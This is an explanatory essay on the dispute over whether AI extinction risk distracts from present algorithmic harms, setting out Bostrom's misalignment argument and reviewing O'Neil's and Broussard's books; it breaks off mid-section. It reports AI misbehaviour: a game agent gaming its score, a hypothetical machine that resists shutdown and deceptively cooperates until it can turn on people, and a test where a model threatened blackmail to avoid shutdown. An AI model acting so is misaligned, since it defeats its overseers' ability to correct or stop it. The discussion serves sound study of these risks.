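# The argument that AI extinction risk is a distraction, in five popular books

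## The dispute over extinction and present harms

Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that future artificial intelligence (AI) systems could escape human control and kill everyone. Critics who call this risk a distraction argue that discussing it draws attention away from harms AI already causes, that it serves the companies that build AI, or that the catastrophe is too unlikely to deserve the worry. Five popular books on computing, published between 2016 and 2025, are often cited together in support of the critics.

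An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, though people in these debates mostly use the term to mean extinction. Present harms are harms that deployed AI systems already cause, such as wrongful denials of work or credit, surveillance, labor exploitation and pollution.

### The extinction argument

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two routes to extinction. In the first, a small group of people causes extinction with a weapon, such as a new pathogen, that AI helped them design and make. The second, which is more prominent in the literature, has five steps and depends on misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend.

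1. Goals are hard to specify. Developers have to turn what they want into a target that a machine can measure, and the two can come apart. In an example from Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), developers trained a program to collect as many points as possible in a racing game, on the assumption that points meant winning. The program learned to go round in circles picking up points instead of heading for the finish.

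2. Most goals make self-preservation and resources useful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagined a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It will calculate more of them if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goal and if it has more computers, so it has a reason to secure all three. A goal with an apparent end point may not help. A machine with the goal of making 32 paper clips could, if extra equipment cost it nothing, go on acquiring equipment to check and recheck that it had really made 32.

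3. Capability may grow fast. I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The result would be superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains.

4. The system may resist correction. By the second step, a machine with the wrong goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off or rewriting the goal. It may also give no early warning: Bostrom's pi machine cooperates for as long as cooperation yields the most decimals, and turns on people once it expects more decimals without them.

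5. People may lose control. A system far better than they are at planning, persuasion and finding weaknesses in software could anticipate whatever they tried next.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to an end, and he argues that more or less any level of it can go with more or less any end. This is his answer to the common objection that anything so clever would see that counting decimals is stupid. His argument also doesn't depend on the machine fearing death. He gives the example of tax returns, which nobody has a "drive" to file. People with very different aims file them anyway, because failing to do so would get in the way of nearly all those aims.

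The third step carries much of the weight, since slow growth would leave time to notice mistakes and repair them. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treated the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. Human engineers supply the effort at first, but the system supplies most of it after what Bostrom called the crossover point. If effort then rises in proportion to ability while difficulty stays level, ability grows exponentially, but it grows at a constant rate if difficulty rises as fast as effort.

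Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a largely admiring review of the book, collected doubts on this point. The economist Robin Hanson thought that innovation is spread over too many people and places for one project to get ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher, found surprisingly little evidence that more spending on a technology speeds its progress. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, suspected that growing complexity might set a limit that no intelligence can pass; eight years later he signed a public warning about extinction. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* questioned the second step, using decision theory to study what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. It found a bias towards preserving those desires, but no general support for most of the other items on Bostrom's list.

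### A present harm

Chatbot makers need people to read and label violent or abusive text so that their chatbots can avoid producing it. In *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay from Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders point to contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work at low pay for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

This case involves none of the five steps. The injury fell on particular people whose employer could have paid them more or exposed them to less, and it did not come from software with a mistaken goal. The evidence also differs. A reporter can interview the workers, whereas the extinction argument concerns machines that nobody had built when Bostrom wrote, so it rests on reasoning, analogy and, lately, tests of weaker systems. (Brookings mentions a test in which a model from the AI company Anthropic sometimes threatened to expose a man's affair if he shut it down.)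 People who start from the Kenyan case tend to ask for labor protections and disclosure, while people who start from the five steps tend to ask for limits on how powerful the next system may be.

### How the quarrel became public

Before 2014, discussion of superintelligence mostly stayed in conference papers and edited volumes. Bostrom's book, recommended by Bill Gates and Elon Musk, brought it to a much larger public. Newspapers and magazines ran rebuttals, and Brundage complained that many of them simply listed the limits of existing AI. Bostrom, who had never denied those limits, argued that the control problem is hard enough to justify starting work on it decades ahead.

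The first open letter was mild. It followed a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, convened in Puerto Rico in early January 2015. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, is dated 11 January. The letter itself, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), mentions "potential pitfalls" but not extinction. Almost anyone in the field could sign its central demand, that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Bostrom signed, as did Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, whom Brookings quoted a decade later among those who doubt that general intelligence will arrive soon. According to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, Musk pledged $10 million within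 days for research along the letter's lines.

In March 2023, four months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI released its successor model, GPT-4. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The signatories asked first whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and whether automation should take all the jobs, and then whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter's footnotes cited both Bostrom's book and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

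Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote that paper, did not welcome the citation. Their reply of 31 March appeared on the site of the DAIR Institute (2023), which Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" drowned them out. They blamed longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh very heavily in present decisions, and objected that the letter did not address three ongoing harms: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. Their objection is too strong on synthetic media, because the letter included a question about propaganda and recommended the watermarks they praised. But they were right about workers and data, since the letter contains nothing about the people who label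 the data or the artists whose work went into it.

In May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind these systems, said he was leaving Google to speak freely about their dangers. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, the Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) responded to both Hinton and the pause letter, and urged attention to "problems of today". They included environmental harm among these problems, with an estimate that a medium-sized data center uses 360,000 gallons of cooling water a day.

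On 30 May, a one-sentence statement put "the risk of extinction from AI" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It did not explain how AI might cause extinction or propose any policy. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organizers said in a preamble that they hoped to open up discussion because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head three leading AI companies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) includes a call to deal with the harms that people already feel, but the widely reported statement itself does not. The company signatures also raised the awkward question of why people who build a technology would announce that it might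 kill everyone.

The journal *Nature* answered in June with an editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, find two complaints in it. The first is that doomsday talk fuels a race between nations, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of AI's risks.

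In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) thought the editorial irresponsible. Both men have directed research at the Cambridge centre for existential risk, so they had a stake in the matter, but their main point is about the consequences of error and does not depend on who makes it. They argued that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. They estimated that commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and suggested that rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from a technology that could cause human extinction. They did not claim to know the actual risk, but they denied that *Nature*'s editors knew it was small enough. They also found it absurd to suppose that people cannot worry about two things at once, and by August Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, were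 asking TIME readers to do that.

### Three separate claims

Critics often combine several objections. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who in 2024 called the extinction claim "very unlikely and speculative" and added that focusing entirely on it takes attention from what matters now. Her first point is about likelihood and her second is about attention. Critics often add a third, about motive.

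The attention claim is that talk of extinction reduces the attention, money or legislation devoted to present harms. Mittelstadt and Wachter made it, and Swoboda and colleagues have since set out a version in formal premises. The claim can be true on its own. Suppose a legislature has time for only one AI bill in a session. Independent scientists persuade its members to restrict dangerous future models, over the objections of every AI company, and a bill on hiring software lapses. Talk of extinction has then harmed job applicants, even though the industry also lost by it and the danger may be real.

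The improbability claim is that an AI catastrophe is too unlikely or too poorly specified to deserve the attention it gets. Brookings calls the prospect of superintelligence remote. The Conversation's *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks* argues that superintelligence is poorly specified because it is by definition something that people cannot understand. That makes it even more speculative than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks, or most economically valuable tasks, as well as people can. If Bengio's wall of complexity exists and the third step fails, the people who worry about extinction are mistaken. But they may still be sincere, their warnings may not bring any company customers, and their salaries may come from donors who would not otherwise have given the money to help the workers in Kenya.

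The claim about motive has a weaker form, that extinction talk benefits AI companies or their funders, and a stronger form, that they promote it because it benefits them. Margaret Mitchell made only the weaker claim in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, when she objected to a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. Reporters had one supporter in mind, Musk, whose foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, with about 3.5 million euros according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Gebru came close to the stronger claim when she described the extinction narrative, in Swoboda and colleagues' summary, as a diversion tactic by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

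AI companies can benefit from the belief that AI may cause extinction without having spread it for that reason, and their motives have no bearing on whether it is true. To establish the weaker form of the claim, that companies benefit, a critic has to trace money, sales or favorable laws to the belief. The stronger form, that they spread the belief in order to benefit, needs evidence of people's reasons, for which company conduct is the obvious place to look. Either form can hold even if the other two claims, that the warning is unsound and that it draws attention from present harms, are false. Suppose an AI company warns of extinction purely to impress investors, but the warning is sound, and the newspapers that hire reporters to cover it keep them on to cover surveillance and low pay. The critics would be right about the company's motive, but present harms would get more coverage than before.

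### The five books

Schneier and Sanders list Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, and Meredith Broussard, who wrote *Artificial Unintelligence*, among the "reformers" who oppose the "doomsayers". Three other books are usually grouped with these two: Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, *AI Snake Oil* by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and *The AI Con* by Emily Bender (who also answered the pause letter) and Alex Hanna. The books by O'Neil, Broussard and Crawford came out before 2023, so they can't be replies to that year's letters and statements.

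| Book | Year | Author's profession | Main subject | Where extinction or superintelligence comes up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Weapons of Math Destruction* | 2016 | O'Neil: mathematician and data scientist | Scoring models in schools, hiring, credit and policing | It does not |
| *Artificial Unintelligence* | 2018 | Broussard: data journalist and software developer | The limits of what computers can do | Early, where she separates general AI from the narrow kind that exists |
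| *Atlas of AI* | 2021 | Crawford: scholar of technology and society | The minerals, labor, data and state power behind AI | Briefly, in the conclusion |
| *AI Snake Oil* | 2024 | Narayanan and Kapoor: computer scientists | Which kinds of AI work and which do not | A full chapter on whether advanced AI is an existential threat |
| *The AI Con* | 2025 | Bender: linguist; Hanna: sociologist | Hype about AI and who profits from it | A chapter on "doomers" and "boosters", the authors' labels for people who expect catastrophe and people who expect abundance |

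## Weapons of Math Destruction: simple algorithms as the danger

Cathy O'Neil, who has a doctorate in mathematics from Harvard, left a post at Barnard College for the hedge fund D. E. Shaw, where she worked during the 2008 crash. She later built models for online advertising. In December 2016 she told the Los Angeles Times that her kind of work had helped for-profit colleges find vulnerable single mothers and load them with debt. The models that worried her were not especially advanced. She uses "model" to mean any simplified picture of the world that someone uses to make predictions, including her own sense of what her children will eat for dinner.

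### Opacity, scale and damage

O'Neil (2016), in *Weapons of Math Destruction*, picks out harmful models by three features:

- Opacity: the people whom the model scores cannot see how it works, or do not know that it exists.
- Scale: institutions apply the model to a great many people, or easily could.
- Damage: the model works unfairly against people it scores, and may cost them a job, a loan or their freedom.

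She treats all three as matters of degree. She counts some small models as weapons of math destruction because they could spread, and some that help many people because they hurt many others. She told the Los Angeles Times that, as a rule of thumb, a widespread and secret model had better be obviously harmless, and that if a widespread model could do harm, its owners must open it to inspection.

The first case in *Weapons of Math Destruction* is the scoring of teachers in Washington, D.C. In 2009 Michelle Rhee, who ran the city's public schools, introduced a rating system called IMPACT. The district fired the bottom 2 percent of teachers at the end of the 2009–10 school year and another 206, about 5 percent, a year later. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, was one of the 206. Her principal and her students' parents thought highly of her, but half of her rating came from a "value-added"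 model that a consultancy, Mathematica Policy Research, had designed for the district. Her score from the model was so low that it outweighed their praise.

A value-added model compares students' test results at the end of a year with their results a year earlier, makes allowances for circumstances such as poverty or a learning disability, and attributes what is left to the teacher. In outline:

teacher's score = average change in her students' results − average change expected of similar students

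O'Neil's statistical objection is that a class has only 25 or 30 students. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. Suppose illness, a family crisis or a bad morning typically moves a child's result by 10 points. The average for a class of 25 will then move by about 2 points (10 ÷ √25) for reasons unrelated to teaching, compared with 0.2 for 2,500 students. If a good teacher adds only a point or two more than a mediocre one, one class's results are not enough to tell them apart.

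Wysocki also suspected an error in her students' starting scores. Many of them came from Barnard Elementary School, where 29 percent of students had tested at an advanced reading level, five times the district's average. Yet many struggled with simple sentences when they reached her classroom. The *Washington Post* and *USA Today* later found high numbers of erasures on answer sheets from 41 schools in the district, including Barnard. Teachers had reason to cheat, since low scores put their jobs at risk and high ones could bring a bonus of up to $8,000. If a child who deserved 40 points arrived with 60, Wysocki could have raised the child's score to 50 and the formula would still have recorded a loss of 10.

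The case meets the test of opacity. Wysocki found nobody who could explain her score. Sarah Bax, a math teacher, pressed Jason Kamras, a district official, for months, and he told her to wait for a technical report. O'Neil tried to get the code behind a similar model in New York and found that the education department could not explain its scores.

The damage to Wysocki was the loss of her job. Kamras maintained that the district had treated her fairly, though he called the erasures "suggestive". A school in a wealthy part of northern Virginia hired her within days, so the lasting loss probably fell on the students she left behind. Scale is the weakest of the three criteria here. Two hundred dismissals in one city are few compared with the millions of people who have credit scores, but other school districts were adopting the same approach.

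The case is weaker evidence than O'Neil's tone suggests. Nobody proved that staff had altered the answers of Wysocki's students, and one good teacher's bad score is little evidence about the other 205 teachers. In 2026 O'Neil called the teacher model pretty much a random number generator, which this case alone cannot support. It does show that the district fired teachers based on scores it had no way to check.

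### How a model confirms itself

Most companies find out when their predictions are bad. O'Neil points out that if Amazon began recommending lawn-care books to teenage girls, the girls would stop clicking and Amazon's programmers would fix the fault. Washington's schools had no such feedback. After the district fired 206 teachers, it could not observe how their next classes would have done, so officials could count every dismissal as a bad teacher removed. Wysocki's later work in Virginia might have supplied some of the missing evidence, but the Washington model didn't use results from Virginia.

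Prison risk scores can more directly help to bring about what they predict. O'Neil's example is the LSI–R, a questionnaire in use since 1995 that at least 24 American states had adopted when she wrote. Its questions cover earlier convictions, but also prisoners' first encounter with the police and whether their friends or relatives have criminal records. The answers depend partly on where the police patrol. A civil liberties group reported that in New York City, black and Latino males aged 14 to 24 were 4.7 percent of the population but 40.6 percent of the people police stopped and frisked, and that more than 90 percent of those stopped had done nothing wrong.

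Some states use the scores only to choose prisoners for programs against reoffending. In others, such as Idaho and Colorado, judges consult them in sentencing, and the loop then runs as follows:

1. A man from a heavily policed neighborhood gets a high score.
2. The judge gives him a longer sentence, partly because of it.
3. He spends the extra years among other criminals and comes out with a record that puts employers off.
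4. Without work, he is more likely to commit another crime.
5. If he does, the statisticians record a correct prediction.

More data will not fix this, because the new outcomes will match the predictions and the model will look accurate no matter how much of the reoffending the prison sentences caused. To find the error, someone would have to compare similar prisoners who served different terms.

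O'Neil grants that risk models make sentences more consistent and, on average, shorter, and she does not conclude that judges should go back to relying on instinct. She told the Los Angeles Times that an algorithm could be racist and still be better than the existing system, and that the useful audit compares a court with the algorithm to the same court without it. That standard is sensible, but it makes the damage test harder to apply, because a model that hurts many people may still hurt fewer than the practice it replaced.

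### Extinction in the book and the essay

O'Neil defines her terms and sets out her argument in the introduction and first chapter without mentioning superintelligence, extinction or a singularity. Later chapters cover finance, college admissions, advertising, criminal justice, hiring, work, credit, insurance and civic life. The "catastrophe" she fears could happen again is the 2008 financial crisis. She asks whether a model can grow exponentially, but she means growth in the number of people it scores, whereas Bostrom meant growth in what a machine can do.

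The book therefore does not argue against worrying about extinction, though people cite it for that purpose. It supports one premise of their argument, that algorithms already do serious and neglected harm, but offers no evidence that talk of extinction caused the neglect. The Washington case suggests instead that the harm was neglected because few people understood the formula and officials wanted to look as though they were fixing the schools. *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms*, a later essay by O'Neil, describes algorithms as the latest tools of power and does not claim that they are society's biggest problem.

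The Washington schools wanted good teaching but rewarded gains in test scores. This is the same mistake as in the racing game, and it is the first of the five steps in the extinction argument. The teacher case lacks the later steps, because the value-added model had no plans and no use for resources, and the district could have stopped using it at any time.

O'Neil came closer to the subject in 2017. That May, she discussed the historian Yuval Harari's prediction that people will merge with technology, which might make the present generation one of the last of *Homo sapiens*, and she hoped he meant it as a warning (O'Neil, 2017). On 4 October, she announced a longer essay in her blog post *Essays* (mathbabe, 2017). The *Boston Review* had published the essay, "Know Thy Futurist", that morning.

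In the passage excerpted in e-flux Conversations' *Know Thy Futurist*, O'Neil sorts futurists into four groups by whether they believe in a singularity and whether the future excites or frightens them. She describes a singularity as a moment when technology, improving ever faster, fundamentally changes existence.

| | Hopeful | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Expects a singularity | Enthusiasts for living forever or enhancing human intelligence; O'Neil put Elon Musk here | AI risk researchers; mostly men, but with more women than among the hopeful |
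| Does not expect one | Enthusiasts for new technology such as cryptocurrency; more women still | People worried about biased algorithms; mostly women, gay men and people of color |

The details of who belongs in each group come largely from phrases that a hostile critic picked out, but e-flux's neutral summary includes the main contrast, that the optimists tend to be rich, white and male and the skeptics tend to come from marginalized groups. O'Neil's work places her in the group that is worried but doesn't expect a singularity.

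O'Neil thought the differences between the groups showed their values, their audiences and "what product they are peddling". This implies that money and status decide whose fears the public hears about. People whom software has already refused a job or a loan have more trouble finding an audience than wealthy men worried about a singularity that may never come. She added that the average person would see no difference between either kind of singularity and a world where they already lose out in every automated decision.

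### Does it matter who makes the forecast?

Five days later the blogger Scott Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex with *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future*. He complained mainly that O'Neil judged forecasts by the people who held them. She described the sex, race, wealth and supposed sexual frustrations of futurists, he wrote, but gave no argument that a singularity would or would not happen. He also thought she had invented a feud between people concerned about superintelligence and people concerned about algorithmic bias. The organizers of a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California were mainly interested in superintelligence, yet they invited experts on algorithmic bias, and the participants signed principles that called for work on both.

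Alexander is right on the main point. An argument about superintelligence is no weaker because rich men like it. Bostrom's reasoning is in print, and anyone who thinks a step fails can say which one. Readers who cannot judge the steps themselves have some reason to ask who believes them, since agreement among twenty people with the same schooling, friends and employers is weaker evidence than agreement among twenty who reached the same view separately. However, a shared background does not identify a flaw in the argument.

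The same method would count against O'Neil. She had started a business auditing algorithms in October 2016, so she stood to earn money if people came to fear them, but that has no bearing on whether Washington's teacher scores were any good. One reader of mathbabe made a similar point more rudely, asking how she would like it if someone dismissed her work on algorithms because of her personal insecurities. Readers also pointed her to Alexander's post, but she did not answer them in the thread.

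Some of O'Neil's specific claims fail for the same reason. She placed Musk among those hopeful about a singularity because he was rich and powerful, even though he had warned that it could doom humanity. Her remark about the average person is also false if taken literally. Alexander objected that a bad singularity would kill the average person along with everyone else. Perhaps she meant that ordinary people would have no say in either future. That is a fair complaint about power, but they would still have a strong interest in which future arrives.

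O'Neil's point about what people notice still holds. She observes in her book that institutions tend to assess the privileged in person and everyone else by machine. If so, a wealthy forecaster is less likely to have received a bad score, or to know anyone who has, and may leave such scores off his list of dangers. A survey could test this. If it found this pattern, that would be evidence that people underrate harm from algorithms, though not that they overrate the risk of extinction. Her question about who chooses which dangers get money and attention also still matters, because a small group of similar people can choose badly even when their forecasts are correct.

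Alexander overreached in places too. He wrote that O'Neil never discusses the singularity in her section on people who believe in it, but she had defined the term elsewhere in the essay, in much the same way he did. He also compared the two kinds of AI worry to two kinds of climate research, one on submerged cities and the other on more frequent hurricanes. This makes the two worries seem more alike than they are, because both climate dangers have the same cause and cutting emissions would reduce both. By contrast, publishing the formula behind a teacher's score would do little to restrain a superintelligence.

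O'Neil later described the divide in a way that avoids his main objection. She recalled that the teachers and truckers she interviewed for her book had talked about algorithms as something happening *to* them, while audience members at her 2017 TED talk talked about new technology as something happening *for* them. This claim is about how technology treats different people, so it can be true whether or not a singularity is coming.

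### "They could be flow charts"

The recollection comes from a July 2026 interview, SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On*. The host, Jon Krohn, asked whether large language models and deepfakes called for a sequel to the book. O'Neil replied that algorithms are terrifying when they combine secrecy, a lack of accountability (nobody in particular has to check for mistakes or answer for them), and a lack of choice for the people who have to use them. They don't have to be complex or technologically advanced. "They could be flow charts," she said. The systems that frighten her most are still the ones that predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, some of which are questionnaires scored by adding up the answers.

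O'Neil's 2016 list included secrecy, which she called opacity. Two conditions about power have since replaced scale and damage, and they fit her reasoning better. A chess program can play better than any human and harm nobody, because nobody has given it authority over anything. A questionnaire can add years to a prison sentence if a judge defers to it. On this view, ranking AI systems by ability does not show which ones do the most harm. The view also reveals a gap in the 2023 pause letter, whose moratorium would not have changed Washington's teacher scores or the LSI–R.

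In Australia, for example, the government introduced an automated system, which O'Neil describes as crude, to recover welfare overpayments. Its designers assumed that each person's income was steady throughout the year. Someone who earned $24,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months without a job would be treated as earning $2,000 a month all year, and would therefore appear to owe money back. Because of this mistake, which a clerk could have spotted, the department went from sending 20,000 repayment letters a year to sending 20,000 a month.

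Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute, a think tank, replied to the essay in which O'Neil told this story. He agreed with her that an algorithm's use matters more than its sophistication, and compared algorithms to hammers, which do good or harm depending on how people use them. He thought people had more to fear from software that recommends prison terms than from software that suggests dates. But he was more hopeful than she was, citing New Jersey, where the jail population fell by 20 percent in the six months after the state replaced its bail system with risk-assessment software.

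O'Neil's examples prove that a simple algorithm can do great harm, but they don't prove that more capable AI would be no more dangerous, just as deaths from knives don't show that guns are no worse. She also confuses complexity with capability. The extinction argument depends on whether a machine can plan, persuade and act, not on how complicated its mathematics is.

Her newest example counts against her argument. In the SuperDataScience interview, she placed chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves among the most terrifying algorithms. No institution makes a child confide in a chatbot, so the example fits badly with her condition about lack of choice. The harm also depends on the chatbot's ability, since no flow chart could hold a conversation that a lonely teenager would take for friendship. She might answer that companies build the product to be hard to leave. That would be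 a kind of compulsion, but it works only because the chatbot is good at conversation.

O'Neil also doubts that AI will become as capable as people fear. She called it implausible that software would soon take over all the work people do on computers, and asked whether anyone would choose a restaurant based on a review written by AI. Her example shows that people want reviewers who have eaten the food, but it is little evidence about programming or planning. Krohn, who had spent 20 years developing his machine learning skills, told her that much of the advantage they gave him had disappeared, and that it would be crazy for him not to use an AI coding tool. One person's experience can't settle a forecast about all office work, but it is more relevant than the restaurant example.

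The largest gap is that O'Neil's remedies all depend on somebody being able to overrule the system or switch it off. She wants audits, lawsuits, published methods and a "cockpit", a panel of measurements that shows operators when a system is going wrong. These are good remedies for teacher scores and prison questionnaires, where people have that power, even though Washington's school officials chose not to use it. The last two steps of the extinction argument concern systems that people can no longer overrule or switch off.

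## Artificial Unintelligence: general AI as a Hollywood idea

Like O'Neil, Meredith Broussard had written the kind of software she criticizes. She had been programming since she was 11, according to The Verge (2018), and she worked as a software developer before turning to journalism, which she teaches at New York University. Unlike O'Neil, who left general AI out of her argument, Broussard discusses it in the introduction to *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018), mainly to explain what existing software is not.

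### General and narrow AI

In the 2010s Broussard built a program to help reporters find stories in public records. Broussard (2025), in *Investigating AI*, a doctoral commentary on her own books, recalls that people most often asked whether it was a machine that spat out story ideas. It wasn't. It laid out data so that a reporter could notice something odd and look into it. She thinks people misunderstand such programs partly because "artificial intelligence" has two meanings:

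- General AI is what she calls "the Hollywood version". It would power a robot butler, and in theory it might become sentient and take over the government.
- Narrow AI is the kind that exists. She calls it "purely mathematical": a program finds patterns in data and uses them for a specific task, such as recommending songs.

The introduction adds that computer scientists gave up on general AI in the 1990s and now call it "Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence". Neither statement is accurate. The phrase usually refers to the method of programming a machine with explicit rules and symbols, and some researchers never gave up on general AI. DeepMind, whose Go-playing program AlphaGo appears in the book, was founded in 2010 with the goal of building it.

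Heath (2021), in *Meredith Broussard, Artificial Unintelligence*, describes Broussard's general AI as a computer with humanlike thought and emotional reactions. The extinction argument depends only on the machine's ability, not on its having emotions. Broussard writes that a computer "doesn't give a flying fig" about what it does, and Bostrom could agree. His pi machine is dangerous because it is good at planning and indifferent to people.

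Broussard coined the word technochauvinism for the belief that technology is always the best solution. RexLegendi's reader review, *Sense and nonsene in AI*, quotes her list of beliefs that often accompany it, including that computers are more objective than people and that social problems would disappear if everyone used computers properly. She would rather people chose whichever tool suits the job. When she investigated why students in Philadelphia's poorer schools kept failing standardized tests, she found that the companies behind the most important tests also published textbooks containing many of the answers, and that the schools couldn't afford the books. Better record-keeping software would not have been enough to solve the problem. Heath notes that some new books sat unopened in closets because nobody had kept the records up to date.

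Technochauvinism is a kind of hope, so the word fits people who expect AI to bring abundance better than it fits people who expect it to kill everyone. But both groups expect computers to become very capable, which Broussard disputes.

### Predicting who survived the Titanic

To show what narrow AI involves, Broussard builds a model that predicts which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic in 1912. Devitt (2018), in *How probing the Titanic sinking demonstrates the shortcomings of AI*, gives the main results. In outline, the exercise works like this:

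1. She starts with a table of passengers that includes their sex, age and fare class, and whether they lived.
2. A program searches the table for patterns that separate the survivors from the dead.
3. Given a passenger's details, the resulting model predicts "survived" or "died".
4. She compares the predictions with what happened. The model is right 97 percent of the time, and the fare turns out to matter most.

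That accuracy would mean about 30 mistakes per 1,000 passengers. Broussard describes two passengers whose fates depended on how far they jumped from the ship, which had nothing to do with sex, age or fare. She argues that no statistical prediction can be perfect "because human beings are not and never will be statistics".

She also points out that an insurer could use the model to justify charging first-class passengers less for travel insurance. She calls this absurd because it would penalize everyone who wasn't rich enough to travel first class. The policy would be unfair even if the model's prediction were accurate.

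She concludes that "there are some things machines will never learn". The Titanic model can't show that, because it might have predicted both passengers' fates if its data had included the length of each jump. The insurance example is more persuasive, but it concerns what people should do with a prediction, a question they would face even if the machine were much cleverer. The 97 percent figure may also overstate the model's accuracy. A program can score well by memorizing the passengers it learned from, so it should be tested on passengers it has not seen, and Devitt doesn't specify whether the figure comes from such a test.

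Her account of AlphaGo has a similar problem. According to Heath, she argues that such programs would be impossible without the millions of hours of human play in their training data. In October 2017, months before the book came out, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, without data from human games. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, though it was still a narrow system.

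### Minsky's circle

Broussard looks to the history of the field to explain why so many engineers expect general AI even though nobody has built it. She looks especially to Marvin Minsky, often called the father of artificial intelligence, who, with three colleagues, wrote the 1955 funding proposal that introduced the term.

In her chapter on Minsky, Broussard tries to show how the dreams of particular people shaped science, business and even law. For example, she traces the internet's lack of national territories to builders who believed they could make a world beyond government, as they had tried and failed to do in 1960s communes. Heath describes two habits that, in Broussard's account, kept such beliefs alive. People treated an expert in one subject as an expert in everything, and valued "genius" over hard work and social skill, which helped keep the field white and male. They also welcomed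 enthusiasm for new technology and shunned critics, so designers had little reason to think about what might go wrong.

Broussard writes that most computer scientists know science fiction well, and that films, television and books shape much of what they hope to make. Towards the end of the book, in a passage RexLegendi quotes, she describes a small, elite group of men "who tend to want to make science fiction real". Computer scientists also influenced science fiction, as when Minsky advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew.

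Broussard explains where the idea of general AI came from, but makes neither an attention claim nor a motive claim. The introduction comes closest to an attention claim when she wonders why schools spend so much on technology when books are cheap and work well. In that example, the money goes to computers out of enthusiasm, not fear. The men in her history sincerely want thinking machines. This is a problem for the stronger motive claim, because people who grew up imagining such machines may be just as sincere when they say they fear them.

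An idea that comes from fiction can still be true. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and the physicist Leo Szilard had read it before he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. As with O'Neil's futurists, the engineers' shared taste for robot stories is a reason to check their arguments but does not refute them.

Broussard's history may also put too much weight on one culture. In a favorable review, *Book Review*, Aggarwal (2019) thought that Broussard blamed Silicon Valley too much for wider injustices, for example by claiming that its drug culture fueled the national opioid crisis. Minsky's circle also can't fully account for the extinction argument, since I. J. Good and Bostrom developed much of it in England.

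### Machine takeover in the book

Broussard mentions the fear of a machine takeover only in passing in these parts of the book. Her introduction names the Terminator among the "dread possibilities" of general AI, then moves on to narrow AI. In chapter 4, after explaining how software recommends songs, she writes that the process "shouldn't make anyone think that the machines are going to rise up". She is right about song recommendations, but nobody had argued that they would lead to extinction. In a review also titled *Artificial Unintelligence*, Doughty (2020) describes her as unwilling to "indulge in apocalyptic thinking" or to recommend giving up high technology.

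### What she has said since ChatGPT

Broussard's next book, *More Than a Glitch* (2023), is closer to O'Neil's subject. She argues that when software treats people unequally because of race, gender or disability, the cause is usually built into the system rather than a passing fault. In one chapter, after her treatment for breast cancer, she runs her own mammograms through an open-source program. The program worked, but it only drew a circle around an "area of concern" on a single image and gave a score between zero and one. She had expected something more like a doctor's diagnosis, based on her whole medical record.

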